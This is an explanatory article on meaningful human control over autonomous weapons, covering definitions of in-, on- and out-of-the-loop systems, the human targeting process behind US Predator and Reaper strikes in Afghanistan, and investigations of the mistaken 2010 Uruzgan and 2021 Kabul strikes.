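# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, from the armed drones of the Afghanistan war to the treaty talks of 2026

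## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and where a human can exercise control

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines alone, decide on the use of force in war, and that they know enough for the decision to count as theirs. The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013 for the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017 they have done so mainly through the Group of Governmental Experts.

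Not every armed drone is an autonomous weapon. The crew of a remotely piloted drone, such as the American Predator or Reaper, sits at a distance, watches the video from the aircraft's cameras and decides whether to fire. Software may hold the aircraft on course, but the crew chooses the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an explainer from a Turkish news channel, contrasts this with using an autonomous weapon, whose user may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons work without artificial intelligence.

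### Critical functions

Selecting a target and applying force to it are a weapon's critical functions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), by the Dutch government's Advisory Council on International Affairs, takes this term from the UN's disarmament research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In this report, a weapon is autonomous only if it performs these functions by itself. By 2015 the X-47B, an experimental drone from the US company Northrop Grumman, had refuelled in mid-air and landed on an aircraft carrier on its own, but neither is a critical function. It had also identified targets on its own, which is much closer to a critical function.

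The most widely quoted definitions are those of the US Department of Defense. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the Department kept the first definition from its 2012 directive, dropping only the word "human" before "operator", while defining an operator as a person.

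Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. If an officer picks out a column of tanks on a road and sends a homing missile at it, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if the missile's electronics determine which tank it hits. If the officer sends the same missile to search a valley for any tank of a particular model, nobody has selected the target, and the missile is working as an autonomous weapon.

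### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject sorts weapons by where the human is relative to "the loop", the process of selecting and attacking a target.

With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and the weapon carries out the attack. Guided missiles have worked this way for decades. The crew of a "fire-and-forget" missile chooses a target and launches, and the missile steers itself there. A human in the loop cannot always call the weapon back. Operators can redirect the latest version of the Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, but they cannot control a fire-and-forget missile after launch.

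Some homing missiles start looking for their target only after launch, when a seeker in the nose switches on and scans the area ahead. The US Department of Defense still counts these as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the targets they chose are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on what the crew does, as well as on the hardware. Weapons that search for a target after launch already existed in the Second World War, when the German navy had a torpedo that ran for 400 metres, switched on microphones and turned towards the sound of a ship's propeller.

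With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks individual targets while a person supervises and can stop it. The Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun system on Dutch frigates, detects incoming missiles and shoots them down without waiting for an order. Its operators know what type of object it will fire at but do not choose the particular missile. The Advisory Council on International Affairs considered such a system indispensable because people cannot react quickly enough to save the ship. The same lack of time weakens supervision, since operators may be unable to prevent a mistaken shot and can reliably only shut the gun down after one. The American definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon is more demanding on paper, as the weapon should be designed to let operators end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

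When a human is out of the loop, nobody can stop the attack once the weapon is activated. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli uncrewed aircraft that destroys radars. Its users set an area, a length of time and the criteria for identifying an enemy radar installation. The Harpy then flies a search pattern over the area and attacks a radar that meets the criteria. The users know the type of target and the area, but not which radar the Harpy will attack. In 2015 the Dutch council could name only a few weapons in service that worked this way.

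One machine can occupy more than one of these positions. South Korea placed a sentry gun, the Samsung SGR-A1, in the Demilitarised Zone on its border with North Korea. The gun has a fully automatic mode, but its users often choose another mode in which people keep full control over firing. An observer who sees only the gun cannot tell which mode it is in.

### The narrow loop and the wider loop

So far "the loop" has meant the seconds or hours in which a person or machine picks a target and strikes it. The Advisory Council on International Affairs called this the narrow loop. It is part of a wider loop, the targeting process by which a military force decides what to attack and which weapons to use. NATO divides that process into six steps, and an imaginary Harpy mission shows what people do in each.

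1. Commanders set the objective, say, to open a safe corridor for their aircraft.
2. Staff draw up and rank the targets that would serve it, here the enemy's air-defence radars, and list what nobody may strike, such as hospitals and embassies.
3. They compare the available weapons with the targets.
4. They estimate the likely harm to civilians, and the commander decides and assigns forces.
5. They plan the mission in detail, and someone activates the weapon.
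6. They assess what the attack did.

In practice the steps overlap and repeat. The Harpy's narrow loop begins only in the fifth step, after activation, when people have already fixed the type of target, the area and the duration. For this reason the council held that such a weapon carries out rules people wrote, in response to what its sensors detect, and does not really decide anything. Software can also be used in the wider loop. A program that ranks possible targets for the staff in the second step changes how people decide, but it does not make any weapon autonomous.

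With an autonomous weapon, the human decision to use force comes earlier, at activation. A rifleman decides when he pulls the trigger, looking at the person he is about to shoot. A commander who releases a Harpy decides at launch to attack whatever radar the aircraft may later find, and cannot revisit that decision. Because the commander cannot see the target, deciding well requires knowing beforehand how often the sensors misread a signal, whether the programmed criteria leave room for a false target, and under what conditions the weapon's behaviour becomes uncertain. Such uncertainty matters less in an area that holds only military targets than in one where civilians live. If the weapon does not suit the place, the commander should not use it.

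One worry about counting the wider loop as human control is that almost any weapon would then pass, since somebody always launched it. The council described one that would fail, a machine that set its own military objective and chose when and where to deploy. It reserved the term "fully autonomous" for such a machine, thought one unlikely within the next few decades, and doubted that any state would want it. American usage is looser, and "full autonomy" there often means only that no human is in the loop. For existing weapons, the harder issue is whether an early decision about a class of targets is informed enough to count as human control, and the law of war offers some guidance on this.

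### What an attacker has to know

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. Three of its rules govern every attack.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets, not civilians or civilian objects, and forbids an attack when there is serious doubt about whether the target is military. An attacker therefore has to know what the person or object is at the time of the strike.

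The rule of proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. To apply it, attackers have to know who and what is near the target and what advantage they would gain by destroying it.

The rule of precaution requires an attacker to keep checking the target, choose the weapon and timing that spare civilians most, warn civilians where possible, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. To do this, the attacker needs up-to-date information throughout the attack and some means of acting on it.

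Each of these is harder to satisfy when the last human decision comes early, because the facts can change after it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a military target while it carries soldiers. It becomes a civilian object again once they get off and it returns to carrying passengers, but an autonomous weapon activated while the soldiers were aboard cannot detect the change unless its sensors can tell the difference. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status is far less likely to change. It would forbid their use against people altogether, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at serious risk of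 unlawful attack.

On this view, the Harpy easily meets the requirement of distinction, because a military radar remains a military object. Proportionality is harder to satisfy, because a commander who does not know which radar the aircraft will hit does not know who lives beside it either. The commander would have to check the surroundings of every site in the search area, or choose an area without civilians. The Advisory Council on International Affairs reached much the same position on more general grounds. It concluded that people must make the legal assessments in the wider loop, and may deploy the weapon only where they are almost certain that its use will not break the law.

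In 2015 the council thought machines would be unable to make these assessments for at least ten years. That period is now over, and software recognises objects far better than it did then. But recognition was only part of the council's case. It also argued that proportionality requires valuing a military advantage, which is partly a subjective judgement and depends on circumstances that change quickly. Sharper sensors do not settle that judgement. The council's evidence on distinction was more mixed than its conclusion. It reported that the South Korean sentry gun could recognise raised arms as surrender and hold its fire, yet it expected no weapon in the foreseeable future to tell a fighting soldier from one who had surrendered or lay wounded. The two statements are presumably consistent because the gun detects only one gesture, in a zone closed to civilians.

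Precaution seems to count most against a weapon that nobody can stop. Against this, the council observed that people have fought without a live view of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons can abort an attack at all. That is fair up to a point, but a catapult stone lands within moments where someone aimed it. A Harpy may search for some time before it finds a target, and the longer it searches, the older its users' information becomes.

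### No agreed definition

States have not agreed on a common definition of an autonomous weapon. The American definition classes the Goalkeeper ship-defence system as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Dutch council kept the term for weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch, so it regarded the Goalkeeper as merely having autonomous functions. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon under both definitions. A treaty that used the American definition would cover ship defences that navies have relied on for years, but one that used the Dutch council's would not.

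Negotiators have also disagreed over whether the definition should include "identify" alongside "select and engage". This was one of the most debated points at a 2025 session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. If a weapon has to do all three without a person to meet the definition, one that selects and fires on targets by itself might fall outside it because a person does the identifying. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, defines the weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. Reaching Critical Will reported that the chair had added a clause to address the fear that "identify" would narrow the scope.

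The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of a later meeting. Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained the paragraph describing these weapons, which he called a "working characterization". According to an automatic UN transcript, he said the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Like the Americans, he distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. A formation that the attack's planners have themselves picked out is a specific group, while a weapon that searches a category and determines for itself what to strike falls within the description. The ICRC had praised the July draft of this paragraph as a "workable and principled definition". Before joining the consensus, Turkey stated for the record that it read the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice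 to future understandings, and that nothing in the text created new legal obligations.

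## 2001 to 2014: machines flew the drones over Afghanistan and people chose the targets

The armed drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan fall outside all of these definitions because people selected their targets. According to the book chapter *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018), the US military flew the Predator unarmed over Kosovo in 1999, using its live video to help find targets for other aircraft. In October 2001, at the start of the Afghan war, American crews began firing missiles from it. The larger Reaper followed in 2007, and crews were still flying both when NATO ended its combat mission in Afghanistan in December 2014.

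The Predator and the Reaper were slow and could stay in the air for many hours. The US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (2009), a plan for uncrewed aircraft up to 2047, lists the Predator with an endurance of 22 hours and a payload of 300 pounds under its wings, and the Reaper with an endurance of 18 hours and a payload of 3,000 pounds. The Air Force used the Predator mainly to watch and the Reaper mainly to strike, but each had daylight and infrared cameras and a laser for marking targets.

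### Two crews and a satellite

Each mission needed two crews. One launched and landed the drone from an airfield in the region. The other flew it by satellite in between, often from a base in the United States. The Air Force called this "remote split operations". It let crews thousands of miles away work in shifts, since one flight lasted longer than any crew could stay alert.

The drones needed a local crew mostly because of the delay in the satellite link. The satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and a radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to one and come down again. If a gust tips the drone's wing, the pilot sees it a quarter of a second late, and the correction takes another quarter of a second to arrive. Video compression, ground relays and the pilot's reaction time add to the delay. This does little harm at 20,000 feet, but a few metres above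 a runway, a pilot may correct a tilt that has already gone and tip the aircraft the other way. The local crew avoided the problem by using a direct radio link, which worked up to about 100 miles from the airfield.

Drones crashed more often than crewed aircraft. In *The new killer drones*, Mayer (2015) attributes this partly to the satellite delay and partly to the crew's narrow downward view, which pilots compared to looking through a soda straw. He also reports the counter-argument that cockpit pilots now depend on electronic sensors too, so being on board helps less than people assume.

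The delay made local crews necessary only because people were landing the aircraft by hand. The Global Hawk, a much larger unarmed reconnaissance drone, could take off and land automatically, although its crew still included a pilot at the launch site. The Air Force hoped to demonstrate automatic take-off and landing for the Reaper by September 2010.

### From detection to approval

An imaginary mission shows how the work was divided between machines and people. A Reaper is circling over a road in southern Afghanistan at night when its infrared camera shows two men digging at the roadside. They may be burying a bomb, or they may be farmers clearing an irrigation ditch.

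The sensor operator sits beside the pilot and steers the camera, zooming in and switching between daylight and infrared images. About 90 per cent of the Air Force's sensor operators had traditionally come from its imagery analysts, so many had practice reading such images. The pilot commands the aircraft, talks to the troops on the ground, and positions the drone so the camera has a clear view and the missile has a clear path.

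A third member of the crew, the mission intelligence coordinator, gathers what other people know about the place, such as whether anyone has found bombs on this road before and whether friendly patrols are nearby. The Air Force created the post for the Predator and Reaper because crews were receiving more information than two people could handle.

Analysts elsewhere watched the same video as the crew and sent in their readings of it. For the 50 round-the-clock patrols it wanted by 2011, the US Air Force expected to need about 5,300 people to process and analyse what drones collected, and 1,650 pilots. Some of the analysts were contractors. The Air Force held that contractors made no targeting decisions, but *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* cites a 2013 Washington Post report in which a contractor watching live video in effect directed a Navy SEAL to a target.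 Analysts had no authority over a strike, but one who told the crew that a man was carrying a rifle might determine whether it happened.

If the digging men threaten American or allied troops nearby, the crew works with a ground controller, a specially trained soldier or airman who directs air attacks for the ground commander. The controller describes the target, says where friendly troops are, and checks that the crew is looking at the same men. The commander decides whether to attack, and the pilot may not release a weapon until the controller clears the crew to fire.

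Before approving a strike, the commander had to apply the rules of engagement, the orders that lay down when forces may use weapons. American rules required positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target was a lawful military target. For most planned strikes, they also required an estimate of civilian harm. Staff based this estimate on the size of the blast, the distance to the nearest buildings and the number of people likely to be inside. A higher estimate generally sent the decision to a more senior officer. A military lawyer could advise that a strike would be unlawful, but did not approve or order it. Troops under fire could act under the rules for self-defence, with fewer steps and much less time.

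Strikes on targets chosen days ahead followed a different procedure. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, describes it for air strikes in general. A team of analysts and weapons specialists picks the target, and a senior official authorises it after consulting lawyers. The pilot confirms that releasing the weapon complies with the rules of engagement, and can call off the attack if, for example, civilians have entered the area. The procedure was the same whether the pilot sat in the aircraft or in a ground station.

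The person who fired therefore rarely chose the target alone. In the imaginary case, the sensor operator found the men, analysts interpreted what they were doing, the ground commander decided to attack them, and the pilot released the missile. Each relied on judgements that others had already made, mostly from the same video. Involving so many people may or may not have made errors less likely, but some Afghan strikes went badly wrong even with all of them taking part.

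### From release to impact

If the commander approved, the sensor operator pointed a laser at the target, which scattered the light. The Reaper's usual missile was the Hellfire, and most Hellfires carried by drones homed in on this reflected light. A seeker in the missile's nose followed only pulses with a code the crew had set beforehand, so other lasers in the area did not divert it. The pilot fired, and the missile moved its fins to keep flying towards the brightest source of those pulses.

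The sensor operator has to keep the laser on the target while the missile is in the air, which may be up to half a minute. The missile stores no description of the men, so if the laser drifts onto a passing car, the missile will steer toward the car.

This arrangement let the crew redirect the missile after launch, which a fire-and-forget missile does not allow. If a child ran towards the men, the sensor operator could move the laser to empty ground and the missile would follow it. But the satellite link delayed both the crew's view of the child and their correction, and in the last seconds the missile could no longer turn far enough. The crew had a real chance to call off the attack with half a minute left, but almost none with two seconds left.

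After impact the drone stayed overhead, and the crew and analysts used its cameras to judge what the missile had hit. Fast jets often had to leave by then.

### What the machines did

The automatic functions in that mission are easy to overlook, because most of them worked without anyone remarking on them.

| Task | What the machine did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Steady flight | Held height, speed and heading, and corrected for wind | Set the values, or flew by hand |
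| Navigation | Flew between waypoints using satellite positioning | Chose the waypoints and changed them in flight |
| Lost link | Followed a stored route while waiting for the signal to return | Planned the route in advance and kept it up to date |
| Camera | Kept pointing at one place, or followed a moving shape | Chose what to follow and took over when the tracker slipped |
| Missile flight | Steered towards the laser spot | Kept the spot on the target |
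| Choice of target | Nothing | Identified it, approved the attack and fired |

The camera tracker came closest to selecting targets, since it could follow a moving lorry without help. But the sensor operator chose what it followed, by picking out a patch of contrast in the picture. The tracker could not distinguish a lorry carrying fighters from one carrying produce, and it might jump from one lorry to another if they passed close together.

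People also did some of the flying. Pilots could fly a Predator or Reaper by hand, supervise it while it flew itself, or let it follow a programmed route. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *keeping the human involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft, complained that people were still "physically flying" both types from ground stations. Even with the automation, each aircraft needed its own crew. Baker wanted one pilot in charge of a fleet of small drones that largely ran themselves, with a human still deciding on air strikes.

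Global Hawk was more automated, and its pilot directed the aircraft more than flew it. The essay in Technology and Society describes it as highly automated but credits it with a low level of autonomy only when it lost its link to the operators and landed itself at an emergency airfield.

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) distinguishes automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system follows a path that people have given it and corrects small deviations, while an autonomous system is given a goal and chooses its own behaviour to reach it, even in situations nobody foresaw. By that standard, almost everything in the middle column of the table was automatic. A Reaper that lost its link, for example, flew the route its crew had stored.

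### Why people kept the choice of target

Flight was the easier part to automate because engineers could state the problem exactly. An autopilot measures the aircraft's height, compares it with the height the pilot has set, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Any failure shows at once, and engineers can test the system thousands of times without hurting anyone. Beldon observed in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), an article for the Royal Air Force's journal, that autopilots already performed some of these functions better than pilots did.

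Crews went on landing Reapers by hand even though Global Hawk could land itself, largely because of how the Air Force acquired the aircraft. People did some of the flying because that was the quickest way to get the aircraft into use. The Predator went to war from a demonstration programme, and the Air Force staffed it with experienced pilots because it could retrain them in about three months. In its roadmap for 2013 to 2038, the US Department of Defense still described its current uncrewed systems as ones it had fielded to meet urgent operational needs.

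Choosing a target was a much harder problem. Target-recognition software of the time usually compared sensor readings with a template of the target. The US Air Force acknowledged in 2009 that this became slower and more complicated with more target types and conditions. Many of the programs looked for military equipment. A tank has a shape and a heat pattern that a template can describe, but an Afghan insurgent wore the same clothes as his neighbours and often drove the same kind of car. Ten years later, progress was still slow, according to the essay in Technology and Society, although the US military had spent two decades and a great deal of money on such systems. Newer versions that used machine learning raised too many false alarms.

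Better cameras and software would have solved only part of this. A program that recognised two men and a shovel perfectly might still have failed to distinguish laying a bomb from clearing a ditch. The answer depended on what the men had been doing an hour earlier, what farmers in that district did at night, and whether anyone had reported a threat on the road. People could at least ask these questions, though they also had trouble answering them.

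#### Autonomous attack already existed

Some weapons of the period, such as the Harpy and Goalkeeper, could still attack radars and missiles by themselves. Phalanx, the US Navy's equivalent of Goalkeeper, also fired by itself once its crew had switched it to automatic mode. Beldon noted that it fired within very tightly controlled limits, and that people usually called it automated because it only carried out instructions that humans had written in advance. A weapon can therefore be "automatic" in the engineers' sense and still select and attack its own targets.

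The Afghan war also involved automatic defensive weapons. The US Army hired Northrop Grumman to install and maintain C-RAM, a gun system that detects and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, at bases during Operation Enduring Freedom, the American name for the campaign. Germany had a similar system, Mantis, developed to protect its troops there. The same armed forces that wanted a person to approve every drone strike were prepared to let a machine fire on a mortar shell, so a general refusal to let machines fire cannot explain why they wanted human approval for drone strikes.

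The two tasks differed in their targets and in the time available. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* reports that more than thirty countries used such defensive systems, typically in fixed positions, in simple and predictable surroundings, and against objects instead of people. Few other things look like a shell flying towards a base at high speed. The shell also arrives within seconds, and a person needs about half a second just to see a problem and begin to act. A Reaper could stay in the air so long that a crew watching a suspect could often wait for hours. The main argument for taking the decision away from people, that they are too slow, therefore did not apply.

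The Harpy fits this account, since it finds a military radar by the signal the radar transmits. But the insurgents in Afghanistan had no network of air-defence radars for it to attack. The kinds of target that machines could find by themselves were mostly missing from this war, apart from the shells and rockets.

#### The sky was safe and the link usually held

Remote decisions also depended on the enemy's limited ability to interfere. The Taliban had no fighter aircraft or modern air defences, so a slow drone could circle overhead all day. They also could not easily cut the satellite link. American commanders could reserve blocks of airspace for drones at will, and the US Air Force recognised that it had developed its procedures for flying them in combat in uncontested airspace.

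The Air Force knew how heavily its drones depended on that link. They relied almost entirely on leased commercial satellites, for which the Air Force competed with television and telephone companies, and on satellite positioning signals weak enough to jam. The Air Force intended to keep crewed aircraft able to attack important targets in case an enemy blocked the links and leaders lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes". Planners evidently saw autonomous attack as one answer to jamming, which became a much more pressing problem in the 2020s.

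A working link made it possible for people to choose targets from far away, but it does not explain why anyone wanted people to make that choice. If the Air Force had trusted the software, it could have used an equally good link to let a crew watch while the software proposed and attacked targets.

#### Rules and authority

The rules of engagement partly explain why people chose the targets. The rules required positive identification and an estimate of civilian harm, and both call for judgements about particular people in a particular place, which no software of the time could make. Mayer connects the rise of drones to this requirement, because forces fighting insurgents had to tell combatants from civilians, and an aircraft that could watch for hours and then fire within moments suited the task.

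But these rules were not written for drones. The British Ministry of Defence, whose air force also flew armed Reapers in Afghanistan, insisted that its rules for using lethal force from them were identical to those for crewed aircraft. The essay in Technology and Society makes a similar point from experience. Its author had guided a fighter towards a target and fired a missile that then homed in by itself, and thought drone crews did the same job from a safer place. The armed forces had therefore carried over much of the division of labour from crewed aircraft.

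Commanders also said they wanted to keep the authority. A British defence minister told Parliament that a trained person was in control of such aircraft at all times, and that the government had no intention of developing systems without a human in the chain of command. In its 2009 plan, the US Air Force wanted commanders to be able to set a machine's level of autonomy for each type of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for people.

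The difficulty of identifying people is the best-supported reason that humans chose the targets from 2001 to 2014. Drones could wait a long time, which made it easy to leave the choice to humans. Commanders' wish to keep authority may have been just as strong a reason, but it was never tested, because nobody had a machine that could reliably pick out an insurgent. The automatic guns at the bases suggest that commanders would give up a decision when a machine did the job well and people were too slow.

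### What American planners wanted to automate next

Keeping people in control of the drones required large staffs. An armed Predator or Reaper patrol, which kept one aircraft in position at all times, could take up to 350 people over 24 hours. By 2011 the Air Force was aiming for 65 such patrols and needed 1,750 pilots, or about 27 per patrol. General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, warned that this growth could not continue indefinitely and wanted automation to reduce the staff needed to fly the drones and process their data.

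The first steps in the 2009 plan were modest. Automatic take-off and landing would come first, followed by automatic flight to and from the patrol area, which could take several hours a day for each aircraft. The Air Force also wanted one pilot to handle up to four drones at once during quiet periods. Four drones would then need three fewer pilots, but each would still have its own sensor operator watching the ground. Planners expected the combined measures to cut the crews needed for transit flights by up to 40 per cent.

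The Air Force also wanted software to take over some of the analysts' work on the video. Most of the footage was used live and never studied again, because nobody had time; in the Air Force's phrase, it "falls on the floor". In 2011 the US Department of Defense went further and called for processing on board the drone, so that it would transmit only critical information and use less satellite capacity. People would still decide whether to fire, but software would select which parts of the scene they saw, and they could not question what it left out.

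Further ahead, the Air Force expected drones to accompany crewed fighters as "loyal wingmen", and a single operator to monitor a swarm that detected threats and targets on its own. The plan listed automatic target engagement for the period from 2025 to 2047, by which time people would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". Political and military leaders first had to settle whether machines should be allowed to make lethal decisions at all, and who would answer for their mistakes. The Air Force wanted that debate to begin soon, so that policy would guide the technology instead of lagging behind it.

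Later documents continued to favour greater autonomy, with somewhat more urgency. In a 2010 study, *Technology Horizons*, the Air Force had made it the "single greatest theme" for its future research. In its 2011 roadmap, the Department sought more autonomy to reduce staffing, depend less on constant high-speed links, and make decisions faster. In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, complained that the armed forces were using too little autonomy. The board was not asking for computers that took independent and uncontrolled action, according to *Defense Science Boards Urges Greater Autonomy for Military Unmanned Systems* (Rees, 2012).

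The next roadmap, for 2013 to 2038, came out as military budgets were shrinking. Defense One's *Pentagon plan calls for smarter, networked drones across air, sea and land* (2014) reported that the Department still wanted more autonomy over the following 25 years, although it expected to spend less on uncrewed systems in the first five. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, noted that the roadmap separated uncrewed systems from autonomous ones and raised ethical questions about policy. It interviewed Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft developer, who thought the move away from human operators was inevitable. He expected autonomous systems to be more accurate and perhaps to harm fewer bystanders, but worried that they would tempt governments to fight in places where they would not send soldiers.

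In February 2014 the Air Force replaced its 2009 plan with the *RPA Vector* (2014), which also covered the next 25 years. That month the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced that the Pentagon would slow the growth of its armed drone fleet. Mayer reports that Hagel did this because the drones worked against insurgents and terrorists but could not operate against enemy aircraft and modern air defences. The United States was turning its attention towards Asia and a possible war with a well-equipped opponent, which could shoot down a Reaper or cut it off from its crew.

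## 2010 to 2021: Afghan strikes in which people decided and were wrong

In February 2010 and August 2021, American forces in Afghanistan watched civilian vehicles for hours, decided that the people inside were about to attack, and killed them. No machine selected a target in either case. The military investigated both strikes, and its files on the first include a transcript of the drone crew's conversation, so readers can follow the decision almost minute by minute.

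### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

At about three in the morning, helicopters landed an American Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), a study for Article 36 based on the military's files, reports that the village was deserted and that intercepted radio calls contained instructions for insurgents to prepare an attack. A few miles to the north, the crew aboard an AC-130, a large gunship, spotted three vehicles driving towards the village.

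The team's ground controller called the vehicles "bad" within about a minute of hearing about them, and added that they would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. Only the vehicles' presence in the area connected them to the radio calls. The gunship's crew could not make out any weapons, so the controller at first planned to fire in front of the vehicles to stop them. The crew suggested that a Predator with better cameras look first, and he agreed.

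The Predator's crew, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, began tracking the vehicles at about 05:10. Two minutes later the pilot reported "definite tactical movement", though he could not identify weapons. When the crew still could not see any rifles, he supposed the men had hidden them under their clothes. The crew reported a scuffle beside one vehicle as a possible use of human shields. When the passengers got out to pray, the pilot took this as proof that they were Taliban. During the same stop, the crew and a team of video analysts in Florida mistakenly identified two rifles.

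At 05:37 the analysts also said they saw at least one child near a vehicle, and the pilot complained that they were quicker to report children than rifles. Two hours later he told the controller that the analysts counted 21 "military-aged males", no women and two "possible children". The analysts had not said "possible" in their original report. The controller asked whether he meant teenagers or toddlers. The crew settled on adolescents, the analysts agreed, and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The exchange took about two minutes, and nobody had seen anything new on the ground.

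After the prayer stop the vehicles turned west, away from the troops. The crew first attributed this to the road. Later the controller wondered whether the vehicles were circling to attack from the side or trying to avoid a fight, but neither he nor the crew suggested that the passengers might not be insurgents. American rules allowed an attack in self-defence against an imminent threat, which did not have to be immediate. As long as the vehicles might still turn back, the crew and the controller could keep treating them as a threat.

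At 08:46, when the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from the troops, crewed Kiowa helicopters, not the Predator, destroyed them with Hellfire missiles and rockets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. The commander on the ground had authorised the attack after about three and a half hours of surveillance. He could not see the vehicles, and the analysts could not speak to him directly, so the Predator's crew and the controller relayed the analysts' observations to him.

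The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling to Kandahar together and in the dark for safety. Elders from their villages named 23 dead, while American investigators could confirm only 15 or 16. The American command publicly reported "up to 23" killed and 12 injured.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, put most of the blame on the Predator's crew and on two command posts that should have analysed the crew's information. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the crew ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. McHale credited the ground commander with patience but found that he had no clear idea who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He also criticised the use of the phrase "positive identification", which the crew and the controller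 applied to single details, such as a rifle, instead of to the target as a whole.

McHale thought the analysts' assessments could have prevented the strike if the crew had passed them on. The transcript supports this only in part, because the controller heard about two possible children more than an hour before the attack and responded by asking how old they were.

McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's force, still reprimanded four officers, which usually ends a career, and admonished two junior ones. He also ordered new training and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew. The two command posts had waited 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths. According to Stars and Stripes, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report them, although the Predator's video showed women and children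 at the scene.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Eleven years later, American troops were evacuating people from Kabul airport as the war ended. On 26 August the Afghan branch of Islamic State, known as ISIS-K, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at one of the gates. Three days later the Americans expected another attack. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said that more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats had arrived in the 36 hours before the American strike. Some of them conflicted with what the drones showed. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly in the intelligence.

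That morning as many as six Reapers watched a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K. At 08:52 a white Corolla stopped there, and two men got out and collected a bag. The strike cell, a team in Qatar according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, followed the car for eight hours. Its passengers unloaded bags and jugs at a second compound, which housed the office of an aid organisation, at about the time that intelligence reported an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies in the city. In the afternoon the passengers loaded the boot with things the cell took for explosives.

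At 16:51 the driver backed into a yard three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come all day. A man walked up to the car, and the cell took him for an accomplice. Two minutes later, having counted two adults in the yard, the cell struck the car with a single Hellfire, set to explode inside it so that fewer people nearby would be harmed. The fireball was larger than the missile should have caused, which seemed to confirm that the car had carried explosives. Later analysis found that the fireball most probably came from a propane tank behind the car.

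The missile killed ten civilians. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American humanitarian organisation. CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, listed the others as his cousin Naser, his 20-year-old son Zamir, and seven children aged 2 to 16. CBS News reported that one child was visible in the drone's video two minutes before launch, but that nobody noticed at the time.

McKenzie attributed the decision to leaders on the ground and the strike cell, who acted under self-defence rules that required reasonable certainty. He accepted responsibility for the result. He said the strike was not rushed, because the cell had followed the car for eight hours, but he also said the threat had left no time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning what people in a place normally do. These statements are hard to reconcile, though eight hours may have been enough to follow the car but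 not to find out who was driving it. The cell had only the last two minutes to check the yard where it struck.

Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, was still calling it "righteous". On 17 September, the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed civilians, and McKenzie apologised (PBS NewsHour, *Pentagon admits to civilian deaths in Kabul strike*, 2021).

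Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then spent 45 days investigating and interviewed 29 people. He found no violation of law and no criminal negligence by any individual. He said the process had failed, one "in which many people are involved", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Janes reported that he thought the cell had wrongly connected the intelligence to that house and that car, though he did not doubt the intelligence itself. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

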